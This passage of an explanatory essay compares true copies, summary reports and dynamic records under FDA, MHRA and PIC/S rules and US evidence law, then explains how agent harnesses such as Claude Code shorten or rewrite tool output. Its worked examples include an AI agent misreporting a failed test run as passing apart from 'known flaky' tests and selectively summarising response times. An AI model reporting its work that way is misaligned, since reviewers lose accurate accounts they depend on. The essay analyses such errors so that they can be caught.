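| The agent's sentence | Failed: it is new wording | Failed | Failed: it omits some facts and adds others | Failed: no command, time or exit code |

The byte-for-byte copy counts as a copy of what the command returned. Any fuller results file written by the test program would need its own copy.

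Whether the structured file is a true copy depends on what the converter keeps. Some test programs print warnings that belong to no particular test, and a converter with fields only for individual tests may drop them. If the team's test cases included no such warnings, the team could validate the converter without noticing that it drops them.

The screenshot fails mainly because the output is too long to fit in it. If the command had printed only ten lines, a screenshot could have shown all of them along with the command, the time, the code version and the exit code. A person could then have compared it with the screen, signed it and dated it, which would have made it a true copy, though inconvenient to search.

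The last 20 lines include the totals, so a reader can see that three tests failed but not which three, and can't check whether those tests were flaky or involved, say, payments. If the harness had shown the model only those 20 lines, they would be the complete text of what the model saw. With the metadata and a proper check, the file could then be a true copy of that text, but not of what the command returned.

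The agent wrote, "Tests pass apart from three known flaky ones." The number three is correct. But there were 424 tests, so a reader would naturally conclude that 421 passed, when actually 412 passed and 9 did not run. The sentence also omits the exit code of 1, which would have stopped many automated release systems.

The phrase "known flaky" appears nowhere in the 9,000 lines, so no one could verify that part of the sentence against them. Even if the team had a list that classed all three tests as flaky, the phrase would come from that list, and a true copy of the output could not contain it.

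The agent could have written "412 passed, 3 failed, 9 skipped, exit code 1" instead, and a second person could have checked all four numbers. That report would be much better, but it would still lack the names of the failing tests and most of the context, so in PIC/S's terms it would be a summary report.

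## Records that a reviewer must be able to reprocess

Reviewers often need to reprocess a record as well as read it. To check an average, for example, a reviewer can easily recalculate it from a spreadsheet of the measurements but not from a photograph of the result. Regulators therefore distinguish static records from dynamic ones, and FDA does not count a static copy of a dynamic record as a true copy.

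### Static and dynamic records

FDA calls a record static if its data are fixed, as in a paper document or an electronic image, and dynamic if its format lets the user interact with the content. FDA's examples of dynamic records are a chromatography file, which an analyst can reprocess so that the peaks appear smaller or larger, and a spreadsheet, in which a user can change the formulas or entries. MHRA defines the terms in almost the same way and adds the example of databases, which let people track, trend and query data.

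An electronic record can still be static, as a screenshot is. Whether a record is static is also partly a matter of degree. If a printout lists 12 weights, a reviewer can type them into a spreadsheet in a minute and reprocess them. A detector that takes ten readings a second for half an hour produces 18,000 readings, which would be impractical to retype.

PIC/S treats the ability to search or query data as part of a record's availability when that ability matters to the data's meaning. PIC/S and MHRA both say that information first captured in a dynamic state should remain available in that state, and the draft PIC/S chapter repeats this. MHRA also considers it inappropriate to keep static data instead of dynamic data if the system can store the dynamic version.

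Reprocessing a record produces a new result and leaves the old one in place. For chromatography, FDA says that firms should not routinely need to reprocess data, but that if they do, they must follow written procedures and keep each result, not just the final one.

### A chromatogram and an infrared spectrum

In liquid chromatography, a pump pushes a dissolved sample through a tube packed with fine particles. The sample's components cling to the particles to different degrees, so they leave the tube and pass a detector at different times. Each component produces a peak in the detector's signal, and the area of the peak is normally proportional to the amount of that component.

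The signal between peaks is rarely flat or exactly zero, so the software draws a baseline and measures only the area above it. The baseline estimates what the signal would have been without the component. An analyst can often move the baseline.

In an invented example, an impurity peak is a triangle 20 seconds wide and 10 units high, so its area is ½ × 20 × 10 = 100. That area corresponds to 0.11 per cent impurity, and the limit is 0.10 per cent. If the analyst raises the baseline by one unit, the triangle above it is 18 seconds wide and 9 units high, so its area is ½ × 18 × 9 = 81. The result falls to about 0.09 per cent, and the batch passes.

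The higher baseline might be correct, because a detector's signal can drift upwards during a run, but the analyst might also have moved it to get a pass. To assess the baseline, a reviewer has to enlarge the foot of the peak, look at the signal on either side and perhaps try the other baseline. A printout may not show enough detail even to enlarge the foot of the peak usefully. If the main peak is 10,000 units high and fills a chart 200 mm tall, the impurity peak is 0.2 mm tall.

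The infrared case involves a different risk. Chemical bonds absorb infrared light at characteristic frequencies, so each material has a pattern of absorption bands that a laboratory can compare with a reference. An FT-IR spectrometer calculates this pattern from its raw signal using a Fourier transform. Chemists express the frequency of the light in cm⁻¹, and the scale usually runs from about 4,000 to 400 cm⁻¹.

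Acetone, a common solvent, absorbs strongly near 1,715 cm⁻¹. If some acetone remains in a sample but the printout covers only 4,000 to 2,000 cm⁻¹, the acetone's strongest band will be missing and the sample may look clean. FDA sees this danger in partial printouts. Printing the full range would remove this danger, but nobody could reprocess the printout.

MHRA also cites FT-IR instruments as an example of equipment that seems simple enough to overlook. A user may be able to manipulate the data, or repeat a test until it gives the desired result, with little chance that anyone will notice.

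### Whether a static record can be enough

FDA does not accept a paper printout in place of a dynamic original record. It gave one reason in an August 2010 answer in its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements*. The binding rules require firms to keep original records or accurate reproductions, and to keep exact and complete backups. A printed chromatogram generally leaves out the injection sequence, the instrument method, the integration method and the audit trail, so it is neither accurate nor complete in the sense the rules require. The agency also said that some firms had misinterpreted an earlier FDA guidance as accepting paper printouts in all cases.

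The 2018 guidance adds that the dynamic format is part of the complete original record. Even if a firm printed the missing settings, a reviewer could not move the baseline on a printout. FDA accepts that laboratories may use printed chromatograms to review results and that firms may show them to inspectors, but the electronic record must still exist and be readily available.

MHRA allows the same exception that PIC/S makes for PDFs: both call it "conceivable" that a firm could justify a static record. MHRA would then expect verified copies of all of the following:

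- the raw data, metadata, relevant audit trails and result files
- any software or system settings specific to each record
- every processing run needed to reconstruct the data set, with its methods and audit trails.

Like PIC/S, MHRA also wants a documented way to verify the printed records, and it expects the approach to be "demanding in its administration".

The list is long because the static version has to replace what the software could have shown on request. If an analyst tried three baselines, the static version needs all three results and their settings. A reviewer still can't find out what result a fourth baseline would have produced.

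The exception apparently exists to keep the requirement proportionate. MHRA insists on a dynamic form where this is critical to the data's integrity or later verification, and PIC/S tells firms to use risk management to decide whether, and for how long, to keep one. If nobody is likely to reprocess a record, maintaining its software for many years may be expensive and of little use. For critical data, MHRA's reasoning is close to FDA's. ECA Academy's *MHRA revises its Guideline on Data Integrity in the short Term* (2015), a trade report on an earlier version of the guidance, said the agency wanted such data in dynamic form so that inspectors could see details that static data cannot provide.

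The disagreement is therefore over whether a firm may decide that a particular record doesn't need to stay dynamic. This probably matters little for a chromatogram used to decide whether to release a batch, since the baseline's position is critical to verifying the result. MHRA's exception is also hard to reconcile with its own statement that paper copies of dynamically captured electronic data cannot be raw data. A firm that answers to all three bodies can avoid the problem by keeping the dynamic file.

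The European draft would also allow firms to convert electronic data to paper, but only if they validate the conversion, verify its accuracy or meet the requirements for systems that mix paper and electronic records.

A stored file is useful only while some program can open it. When a supplier stops supporting old software, PIC/S and MHRA suggest running it in a virtual environment (a simulated computer inside a newer one) for as long as possible. After that, they accept that a firm may have to move the data to a format that loses some of the ability to query, trend or reprocess them. PIC/S wants the firm to weigh the risk of losing access to the data against the risk of losing those functions, and to document its controls.

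FDA's guidance has no matching allowance. It permits a true copy in another format if the copy preserves the content and meaning of the original and a suitable reader is readily available.

### What a reviewer needs from an agent's tools

Most tool output is text, which is unusually easy to reprocess. Ordinary programs can search, sort and filter it, and will probably still be able to in twenty years. A team loses this advantage if it keeps only a screenshot or the agent's summary, and can lose it if it keeps the text without the information needed to interpret it.

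| Tool output | What the reviewer needs | A question this can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Query result | The rows, the full query text, the time of the query and the schema (the names, types and units of the columns) | Did the query leave out failed requests? |
| Log file | The complete log for the period, with its time zone and the level of detail the program was set to record | What happened just before the first error? |
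| Data table | Unrounded values, formulas, the schema and the time of the snapshot | Does the total include rows with missing values? |
| Computational notebook | The code, input data, order of execution, software versions and any random seed | Does this code really produce this chart? |
| Web page | An archive of the page and the files it loads, with the address and the time of the request | Was there a condition in a section that had to be opened? |

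A computational notebook combines code, results and commentary in one document. A person or an agent can edit its blocks of code and run them in any order, so a chart may come from code that no longer appears. For example, an agent might draw a chart of requests slower than 1,000 ms, then change the limit in the code to 500 ms without redrawing the chart. The saved notebook would then show the new limit above the old chart. A reviewer who has the notebook and its input data can run the blocks in order and find the mismatch, but a reviewer who has only a PDF of the notebook can't check whether the code shown produced the chart.

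Similarly, the supplier's support page in the release check might put the condition about paying for extended support in a section that opens only when a reader clicks on it. A screenshot taken with that section closed would show the date of 31 March 2027 without the condition. An archive of the page could preserve the hidden text if it captured everything the page loaded.

### The average response time

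The agent reported that "responses average 198 ms", and its arithmetic was correct:

(980 × 100 + 20 × 5,000) / 1,000 = (98,000 + 100,000) / 1,000 = 198 ms

However, 98 per cent of requests took 100 ms and the other 2 per cent took five seconds, so none took close to 198 ms. The 20 slow requests account for more than half of the total time.

If all 1,000 requests had taken 198 ms, the average would have been the same, but the service would have been very different to use. If slow requests occur independently, the chance that a page making ten requests has at least one that takes five seconds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. A reader can find the slow requests by sorting the rows, but not from the average alone.

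A fuller summary might have revealed the slow requests if it had included the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 per cent of requests finish, which is 5,000 ms. But adding the 95th percentile to the average would have made the report look even more reassuring, because that figure is only 100 ms. Whoever writes a summary has to choose its figures before knowing what a reviewer will ask.

All 20 slow requests in the rows took exactly 5,000 ms, which suggests that the service times out after five seconds. If so, these requests may have failed, and 5,000 ms is the time limit rather than the time they needed to finish. Neither percentile shows whether they failed, but a reviewer could check this if the rows also contained a success or error code for each request.

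An agent might reasonably have treated the 20 requests as errors, left them out and reported an average of 100 ms. Like the choice of baseline, this decision greatly changes the result and may not be justified. MHRA allows a firm to exclude data only with a valid scientific justification. It also requires the firm to keep the excluded data in a format that lets a reviewer check the decision, which here means keeping all 1,000 rows.

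If the agent had told the database to calculate the average, the team would not have had the rows. The query would have returned only the number 198, and even a perfect copy of that output would not have helped the team find the slow requests. MHRA expects firms to justify how much data they collect and how detailed it is. For agents, this means that someone should consider what data a query retrieves as well as whether the harness saves it.

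Sometimes a firm cannot get the detailed records. MHRA gives the example of an MRI scan on a machine that the study's sponsor does not control, where the operator can provide only summary statistics. MHRA asks the firm to document the risks and what it did to reduce them. A team whose monitoring supplier provides only hourly averages could do the same, so that a later reviewer knows the individual rows were never available.

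### Replaying a run and running it again

Whether a software team needs to keep all this output, when it could run the same command again, depends on the difference between replay and re-execution. To replay a run, a program reads the stored outputs back in order, without calling the tools or the model. To re-execute it, the harness makes the calls again and receives new outputs.

Programmers used recordings in this way long before they built agents. *Good to Go* (2026) mentions rr, a tool that records a program's execution so that a developer can step through it again, and test tools that save a website's responses to a "cassette" and play them back. Recent research applies the idea to agents, largely to find out why a run failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares an agent's recorded observations, reasoning steps and tool calls to the execution trace that programmers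 inspect when debugging ordinary software.

*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes SymTrace, a recorder for multi-agent systems. It intercepts each request to a model or tool, lets it through, and records the request, its result and its position in the run. This preserves values that could differ if the system ran again. SymTrace also records how the events depend on one another, and stores all of this with the task and the system's configuration.

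A recording should include tool calls that never ran. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness with a replay function, in which each attempted tool call should leave a record of whether the harness permitted it. A denied or cancelled call also gets a record of how it ended, and should not look like a successful call. FDA's rule about aborted chromatography injections similarly lets a reviewer see what someone tried as well as what succeeded.

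*PACE* (2026), which describes a system for restricting what agents may do with their tools, distinguishes replay from re-execution. Its replay program reads the stored model outputs and tool events and rechecks every policy decision. The replay succeeds only if all the deterministic fields (those that should be the same every time) match. A separate "live" mode calls the model again, and *PACE* classifies the result as a non-deterministic replication.

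*Good to Go* uses "deterministic replay" to mean repeating a recorded sequence of tool calls without a language model, but with current values filled in. This suits its purpose of performing routine tasks cheaply, but in the sense used here it is re-execution rather than replay. A team that buys a "replay" feature should therefore check whether it returns the recorded data or current data.

With the stored response times, a reviewer could recalculate the average, leave out the 20 slow requests or look for other patterns. The reviewer would need new tool calls to get the times for a different week or to find out whether the database had recorded them correctly.

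Recordings can also contain passwords or personal data. *Chronicle* (2026), which uses recordings to test agents after a change, removes sensitive values before storing anything and keeps the structure that its tests need. That is sensible for testing, but a reviewer can't reprocess the removed values, so such a recording is not a complete original.

### When a second run gives a different answer

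Re-execution of the release check can fail because the database and the supplier's page may both have changed since the run, and a reviewer may not know it. If the page now gives December 2026 as the end of support, a reviewer who compares it with the agent's report may wrongly conclude that the agent misread the page.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that investigate financial transactions. Running the agent against a live tool whose data have changed is a different test from running it against a "frozen" copy of the tool's earlier response. The paper also warns that a second run can reach the same decision through different tool calls and may use different information. Comparing only the final answers would not reveal these differences. A second run of the whole agent is therefore weak evidence of what the agent did the first time.

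Chance can also change the result. Many programs use random numbers, for example to shuffle the order of tests. They usually generate these from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence in the same software. Saving the seed helps, but it doesn't control other sources of variation, such as network delays or which of two simultaneous operations finishes first.

If the three failing tests in the release check really are flaky, each with an independent one-in-five chance of failing, the probability that all three pass on a second run is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. A reviewer could therefore learn very little from a clean second run about whether the agent had reported the first run correctly.

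A team that can repeat its tests may also be tempted to stop at the first clean result. With the same odds, it has about an 88 per cent chance of getting one within three runs. FDA calls the laboratory equivalent, such as testing different samples until one passes, "testing into compliance" and prohibits it. A software team may have good reasons to repeat a flaky test, but a reviewer needs the failed runs to know how many attempts it took to pass.

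Some calls change the system they act on. If an agent creates a customer account, the first call may return "account created", and the same call repeated later may return "account already exists". Both messages are correct, but the second is not a copy of the first. Repeating a payment would be worse, because the customer might pay twice. A team can sometimes repeat such calls safely in a test environment, but the output will then describe the test environment.

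Re-execution works best for a calculation on fixed inputs, such as counting the errors in a saved log file. Even then, the team has to keep the inputs and enough information to recreate the software. For example, the manifest that accompanies the *PACE* experiments lists the exact version of the code, an identifier for the packaged software environment, the revision of the data, the version of the model and the random seed.

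The team also needs something from the first run to compare with the second. With a hash of the first output, they can check whether the new output is identical, but if the hashes differ, they can't tell what changed unless someone kept the first output itself.

A new test run is still better than a stored record for finding out whether the service is ready today, but the team needs last week's output to check whether last week's report was accurate.

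## What regulators and courts allow a summary to do

Regulators require firms to keep original records, but they do not expect everyone who uses a result to read them. A company that buys an ingredient from a distant factory may receive two pages of results drawn from thousands of pages of records. The MHRA Inspectorate accepted in 2015 that organisations have to rely on summary reports to keep the supply chain moving, but warned that a failure at one site weakens every site downstream. Regulators therefore attach conditions to the use of summaries, and American courts set similar ones.

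### The summary report as its own category

Under the PIC/S guide, a site that receives data from a sister company or a contractor should maintain the data as true copies where appropriate. If a document does not meet the requirements of a true copy, the site may use it as a "summary report". The guide gives the example of a summary of complex analytical data.

This definition sets no minimum content, so it covers a one-line message with four correct numbers as well as a 60-page report with charts.

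The two categories can also overlap. The guide lists analytical summary reports among the paper originals that firms copy and send to each other. A signed photocopy of such a report can be a true copy of the report but is still only a summary of the data. A buyer who sees "true copy" stamped on the first page might wrongly think the stamp covers the measurements behind the report.

### The PIC/S conditions

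PIC/S calls the remote review of summary reports a common necessity. However, these reports often leave out critical supporting data and metadata, so the recipient cannot review the original data. The guide's conditions follow in chronological order.

1. The two parties set out in a quality or technical agreement how the supplier will generate, transfer and verify summaries.
2. Before accepting any summary data, the recipient evaluates the supplier's quality system and its compliance with data integrity principles.
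3. The supplier prepares each summary under the agreed procedure, and authorised staff at the original site review and approve it.
4. The supplier's Authorised Person signs a declaration that the summary is authentic and accurate.
5. The recipient treats the summary as one element in the transfer of data and does not rely on it alone. The same applies to inspectors.

The evaluation in step 2 is the most demanding. PIC/S says that a desk-based assessment is normally neither acceptable nor sufficient to establish compliance. For an outside supplier, it expects an on-site audit when the risk warrants one. The audit should establish that the supplier's data are true and examine how its summaries are produced and distributed. Between sites of the same organisation, internal audit reports or evidence that the site follows corporate procedures may be enough.

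Auditors go in person because a laboratory that deletes its failed results can send the same summary as one that never had any. On site, an auditor can open the chromatography software and compare the number of injections with the number of reported results. A recipient who only asks for more documents will get the ones the supplier chooses to send.

The signed declaration makes a particular person answerable for authenticity and accuracy, but it does not mention completeness. In the earlier impurity example, a person could sign for the passing result of 0.09 per cent as accurate and leave out the failing result from the first baseline, and the recipient would have no way to notice. PIC/S would probably object, since it defines accurate records as a truthful representation of facts.

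MHRA has similar rules in its section on data review. The recipient should evaluate the provider's data integrity controls before using the information. If one organisation generates the data and another reviews them, the two must agree on and document their responsibilities. MHRA also suggests questions for routine review, including whether the data set is the only one the activity generated, which a recipient can't tell from a summary.

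### Validated and locked reports

Much laboratory software lets users design their own reports. MHRA allows firms to build key actions into these reports if the reports are validated and locked against changes. It accepts that automated reports may then reduce the checks reviewers need to make.

Suppose a firm sets up a report that lists every injection in a chromatography run, including aborted ones, with the settings for each. The firm validates the report by running it on test data that contain aborted and repeated injections and confirming that all of them appear. It locks the template so that analysts cannot edit it. A reviewer can then look for suspicious injections in the report instead of searching the whole system.

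The report must be both validated and locked. An analyst can later add a filter that hides the aborted injections if the report is validated but unlocked. Locking a report that nobody tested may preserve a faulty filter that hides the same injections every time. When a report meets both conditions, the reviewer no longer has to confirm that someone copied the figures correctly, but still needs the dynamic file to judge whether a baseline was reasonable.

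### Certificates of analysis and exception reports

The certificate of analysis is probably the summary that medicines firms exchange most routinely. The PIC/S draft of Chapter 4 describes it as a summary of test results on samples of a product or material, together with an evaluation of whether they comply with a stated specification. A certificate might list a purity of 99.2 per cent, the limits of 98.0 to 102.0 per cent, and the word "complies".

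This summary is more useful than most because the firm set the tests and limits in the specification before it had any results, so whoever writes the certificate can't just pick the flattering figures. The format still doesn't show how many attempts it took to reach each figure.

An exception report is more selective because it lists only what departs from preset limits. MHRA defines it as a validated search tool that identifies and documents predetermined "abnormal" data or actions that need a reviewer's attention. Firms may use exception reports to review audit trails instead of reading every entry.

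The draft Chapter 4 allows something similar for the record of how a firm made a batch. If a validated process is continuously monitored and controlled, automatically generated reports may be limited to compliance summaries and reports of exceptions and out-of-specification data. The 2011 chapter has the same note. The draft also suggests that validated electronic controls on a packaging line may justify leaving the quantities of packaging material out of the packaging record.

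Suppose a dryer must stay between 58 and 62 °C for eight hours, and a sensor records the temperature every ten seconds, producing 2,880 readings. If three of them exceed 62 °C, a report that lists those three with their times will help a reviewer more than the full log. But the report could miss several problems.

- The dryer runs at 61.9 °C all night because its control is drifting. Every reading is within the limits.
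- The sensor sticks at 60.0 °C for three hours while the real temperature rises.
- The sensor loses its connection and records nothing, so the report is empty, just as it would be after a perfect run.

The regulators' conditions deal with part of this. The limits must be set in advance, so nobody can widen them later to hide a bad night's readings. Validating the search tool should show that it catches departures, at least if the firm tests it on data with known faults, including gaps and frozen readings. Validating the process should show that a batch dried within these limits will normally be good. Without that evidence, an empty exception report would show only that the temperature stayed between two arbitrary numbers. Continuous monitoring matters because a tool can't find exceptions in periods that nobody measured. A firm can also have the report state how many readings were checked,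 so that "0 exceptions in 2,880 readings" looks different from "0 exceptions in 0 readings".

The full log must also remain accessible. Under the PIC/S draft, all records should be available to the Qualified Person, who certifies a batch for sale, when they decide whether to release it. MHRA expects reviewers to have enough knowledge and system access to examine the relevant audit trails, raw data and metadata. An exception report therefore reduces what a reviewer has to read first, but the firm still keeps the same records.

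### When the original is out of reach

All of these arrangements depend on the supplier having the originals and on someone being able to inspect them. But in MHRA's example of the MRI scan, the study's sponsor can get only summary statistics and has to document the risks.

The risk depends on what the statistics could hide. Suppose the operator reports that the tumours of 20 patients shrank by an average of 12 per cent. If one patient's scan was wrongly recorded as showing a 100 per cent reduction, the other 19 averaged only about 7 per cent, because (20 × 12 − 100) / 19 ≈ 7.4. The sponsor can't detect the error from the average. It could ask for the 20 individual figures, or for the median and range, which would at least reveal an extreme value. It could also ask the hospital to keep the scans for an agreed period, or it could pay an independent radiologist to read some of them at the hospital.

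None of these measures would make the statistics a true copy. MHRA's allowance covers only data that a firm could not practically keep, so it is unlikely to apply to a firm that deleted its own scans to save space.

### Originals and lost records in American courts

Courts also have to decide when a party may describe a document instead of producing it. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains the official text of the evidence rules for United States federal courts, with amendments up to 1 December 2024.

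Under Rule 1002, a party who wants to prove the content of a writing, recording or photograph needs the original, unless another rule or a statute provides otherwise. The rule applies only to proving content, so a witness who saw a customer pay can describe the payment even if a receipt exists. But if the witness knows about the payment only from reading the receipt, the party normally has to produce the receipt, because the witness is describing its content.

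Rule 1001 defines "original" more broadly than the medicines regulators do. For electronically stored information, any printout or other output readable by sight is an original if it accurately reflects the information. A printed chromatogram could therefore be an original in court, although not for FDA. The difference arises because Rule 1002 concerns proving what a record contains, not reprocessing it. A printout that cut off part of a spectrum might not count as an original even in court.

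A "duplicate" is a counterpart made by a mechanical, photographic, chemical, electronic or equivalent process that accurately reproduces the original. Rule 1003 makes it as admissible as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to admit the duplicate. A party doesn't need a signature on each photocopy, as a firm would under the signature route to a true copy, and it is up to the other side to object.

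Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the content, which can include a witness's recollection, in four situations:

- all the originals are lost or destroyed, and the party offering the evidence did not lose or destroy them in bad faith
- no available judicial process can obtain an original
- the opposing party had the original, knew that its content would be at issue, and failed to produce it
- the document is not closely related to a controlling issue.

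If the parties dispute whether other evidence of a lost document's contents is accurate, Rule 1008 leaves that question to the jury. A firm that wiped its server by mistake could still offer an employee's memory of the data. A medicines inspector would treat the same loss as a deficiency, however well the employee remembered the data.

### Summaries and illustrative aids

Under Rule 1006, the court may admit a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of voluminous records that it cannot conveniently examine. The records themselves must be admissible. The party offering the summary must make the originals or duplicates available for the other parties to examine or copy at a reasonable time and place, and the judge may order that party to bring them to court.

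Suppose a customer sues a company over slow service, and the company offers a chart showing last year's average response time, 198 ms, calculated from millions of log entries. The customer is entitled to examine those entries. If they follow the same pattern as those in the release check, the customer's expert will soon find that one request in fifty took five seconds, and can show the jury a second chart. The rule gives someone with a strong motive the means to find what the company's summary omits, though it doesn't require the summary to be balanced.

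Under the version of Rule 1006 in force since December 2024, such a summary is admissible "as evidence", whether or not anyone has introduced the underlying records. Some courts had previously treated these summaries only as aids to the jury, and others had required the party to introduce all the underlying records. The amendment resolved a split among the appeals courts, according to *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024* (2024), a notice from the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' association. The committee approved the amendment unanimously, together with a new Rule 107, according to the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2023).

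Rule 107 covers illustrative aids, such as a diagram or an animation that helps the jury follow other evidence. It set the first standards for such aids in federal trials, according to *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025). The judge weighs an aid's usefulness against the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion and delay. Under the rule's text, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, an aid is not evidence, and the jury may not have it during deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause.

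The same response-time chart could come under either rule. If the company offers it to prove what the log contains, Rule 1006 applies and the company has to make the log available to the customer. If it offers the chart only to help the jury follow an engineer's testimony about the log, Rule 107 applies and the testimony is the evidence.

### Certified machine records and proposed Rule 707

Before a court considers what a record proves, the party offering it has to show that it is what the party claims. Since December 2017, two provisions have let a written certification do this in place of a live witness. In the House Judiciary Committee's text, Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a "process of digital identification" authenticates the copy, usually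 by comparing hashes.

Both rules require a qualified person to certify the facts, and the other side must receive written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certification. Unlike MHRA's definition of a true copy, they require this certification even when the process is sound. The certification establishes only where the record came from, so a correctly certified log may still contain false entries.

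These provisions were not written with AI conclusions in mind. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied, and it covers AI output that an expert relies on. But in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explains that the rule does not clearly apply if a party offers the output directly, for example under Rule 902(13), or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". He adds that the hearsay rule probably doesn't help either, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

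The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same content would count as expert testimony from a human witness. It would have exempted the output of simple instruments such as thermometers and scales, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Critics still feared that it would cover geolocation data and surveillance footage. Others told the committee that there was not yet a problem to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

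In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and redrafted it. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof. Some commenters had suggested accepting unbiased validation tests as such proof, which would bring the courts closer to the medicines regulators' idea of a validated process.

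The rule is still a proposal. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a law firm's update, reports that the committee heard from expert panels on 15 October 2026 and that the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. New evidence rules normally take effect on 1 December, so the earliest likely date is December 2029.

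### What the two traditions share and where they differ

Inspectors and courts both accept a summary more readily when the originals still exist and someone other than its author can examine them. Both want that examination to be possible before anyone relies on the summary. They also want to know who vouches for its accuracy and why any original is unavailable. Their other requirements differ.

| Question | Medicines regulators | Federal evidence rules |
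|---|---|---|
| When is a summary acceptable? | When the parties are remote from each other and the recipient has evaluated the supplier | When the records are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court |
| Who checks it? | Authorised staff at the supplier, then the recipient through its evaluation or audit | The opposing party, by examining the underlying records |
| Who answers for it? | The Authorised Person who signs the declaration | The party that offers it, usually through a witness |
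| What can it do? | Support a decision, but not as the only basis | Prove the content of the records |
| What if the original is lost? | The firm has failed to keep a required record | The court may hear other evidence if the party did not act in bad faith |
| Is a printout of electronic data an original? | Not if the system holds a dynamic record | Yes, if it accurately reflects the information |

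Much of this difference comes from who can find the faults. In a lawsuit, the opponent has a reason to search the records and a legal right to see them, so the court can admit a partisan summary and let the opponent challenge it. A patient who takes a tablet has neither, so regulators require checks on the supplier before the summary arrives.

Courts also have to reach a decision even when the evidence is poor, so they will hear a witness describe a lost document from memory. A medicines firm with inadequate records can hold the batch back instead.

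## How agent systems alter tool output before it is reported

Several programs may shorten, convert or delete a tool's output before an agent writes its report. Developers usually intend this. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and its responses get worse as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a page for developers who use Claude models.

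The limits differ between products and change often. Anthropic documents those of its coding agent, Claude Code, in unusual detail, so many of the figures in this section come from that product as it stood in September and October 2026.

### Long command output

As Anthropic explains, the developer's application runs the commands Claude requests, so its operators can keep each output regardless of what the model later receives.

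The agent may already have shortened the output in the command it wrote. Programmers often add `| tail -20` to a command to get only the last 20 lines, and an agent can do the same. In the release check, the harness would never receive the other 8,980 lines. The exit code would probably change too, because shells normally report the code of the last program in a pipeline. The tests exited with 1, but `tail` would exit with 0, so the run would look like a success.

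If the agent asks for everything, Claude Code applies its own limits. In September 2026, Anthropic documented different ones for successful and failed commands.

- After a success, the model receives up to about 30,000 characters. If the output is longer, Claude Code saves it to a file, cut off at 64 MiB, and gives the model the file's location and a short preview from the start.
- After a failure, the model receives up to about 10,000 characters. If the output is longer, it gets an excerpt from the beginning and the end, with no file location.

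Claude Code treats an exit code of 1 as a failure except for a short list of commands, such as the search program `grep`, for which 1 means that it found no match. The test command in the release check is not on that list, so its exit code of 1 would count as a failure. If its 9,000 lines of output average 60 characters, they total 540,000 characters and the model receives less than 2 per cent of them. The names of the failing tests are in the middle and would most likely be missing. The agent could have opened a file with the whole output if every test had passed, but not after a failure.

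Claude Code writes the full output to a working file as the command runs, so the output exists for a while even after a failure. But the agent isn't told where that file is, and the user may not know it exists.

Users can change some of these limits. The setting `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH` controls how many characters Claude Code reads back from the working file, with a default of 30,000 and a maximum of 150,000. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* described it as the length above which the program cut out the middle of an output. A reviewer who relies on today's documentation may therefore misjudge what output the model received in an old run.

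When a file is too long to read whole, Claude Code returns the first page with a notice of how much the model received, according to Anthropic. The agent can then read the rest. Claude Code also shrinks large images and may recompress them, so the model may judge a screenshot from a less detailed version than the file on disk. If an agent reports that a banner just touches the log-in button, a reviewer should find out which version the agent saw.

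A harness can also replace a result with a false one. Before version 2.1.208, if Claude wrote an invalid search pattern, Claude Code's search tool returned "No files found" instead of an error, even when the text was in the files. An agent that then reported "the code contains no stored passwords" could have been wrong even though it restated its tool's output correctly.

Sometimes the output is accurate but omits the cause of a failure. On Linux, a team can cap the memory that Claude Code's commands use. If a command can't stay under the cap, the operating system kills it. The result doesn't include any information about the cap, so an agent could easily blame the code under test.

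### Web pages and second-hand answers

An agent that fetches a web page may never receive the page. Claude Code's WebFetch tool works as follows, according to Anthropic.

1. The agent supplies an address and a prompt describing what it wants from the page.
2. The tool downloads the page and converts HTML, the code of a web page, to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links.
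3. For most pages, a separate model call applies the prompt to the converted text.
4. The agent receives the answer from that call, not the page.

Anthropic calls this "lossy by design". In the release check, the agent might have asked, "When does support for this library end?" The second model could correctly answer "31 March 2027" and leave out the condition about paying for extended support, since the agent hadn't asked about conditions. The agent's report would then match the tool output in the transcript, and a reviewer comparing the two would find no error, because the second model dropped the condition before the agent received the output.

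A negative answer is even less reliable. Anthropic warns that if, according to the result, a page doesn't mention something, the prompt may not have covered it.

The tool reads up to 100,000 characters of a page per call. Since version 2.1.290, it has reported to the agent how much of a longer page went unread. In earlier versions, an agent could more easily have mistaken the first part for the whole page.

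The server may also send the agent a different page from the one a person would see. WebFetch requests Markdown in preference to HTML, and some servers provide a Markdown version. If a supplier updates only its HTML page, the agent and a customer could read different support dates at the same address on the same day.

Before version 2.1.212, when an Anthropic service was overloaded, Claude could receive the error text as if it were page content or search results. Anthropic has fixed this, but a transcript from an older version might still contain an error message that looks like something the website published.

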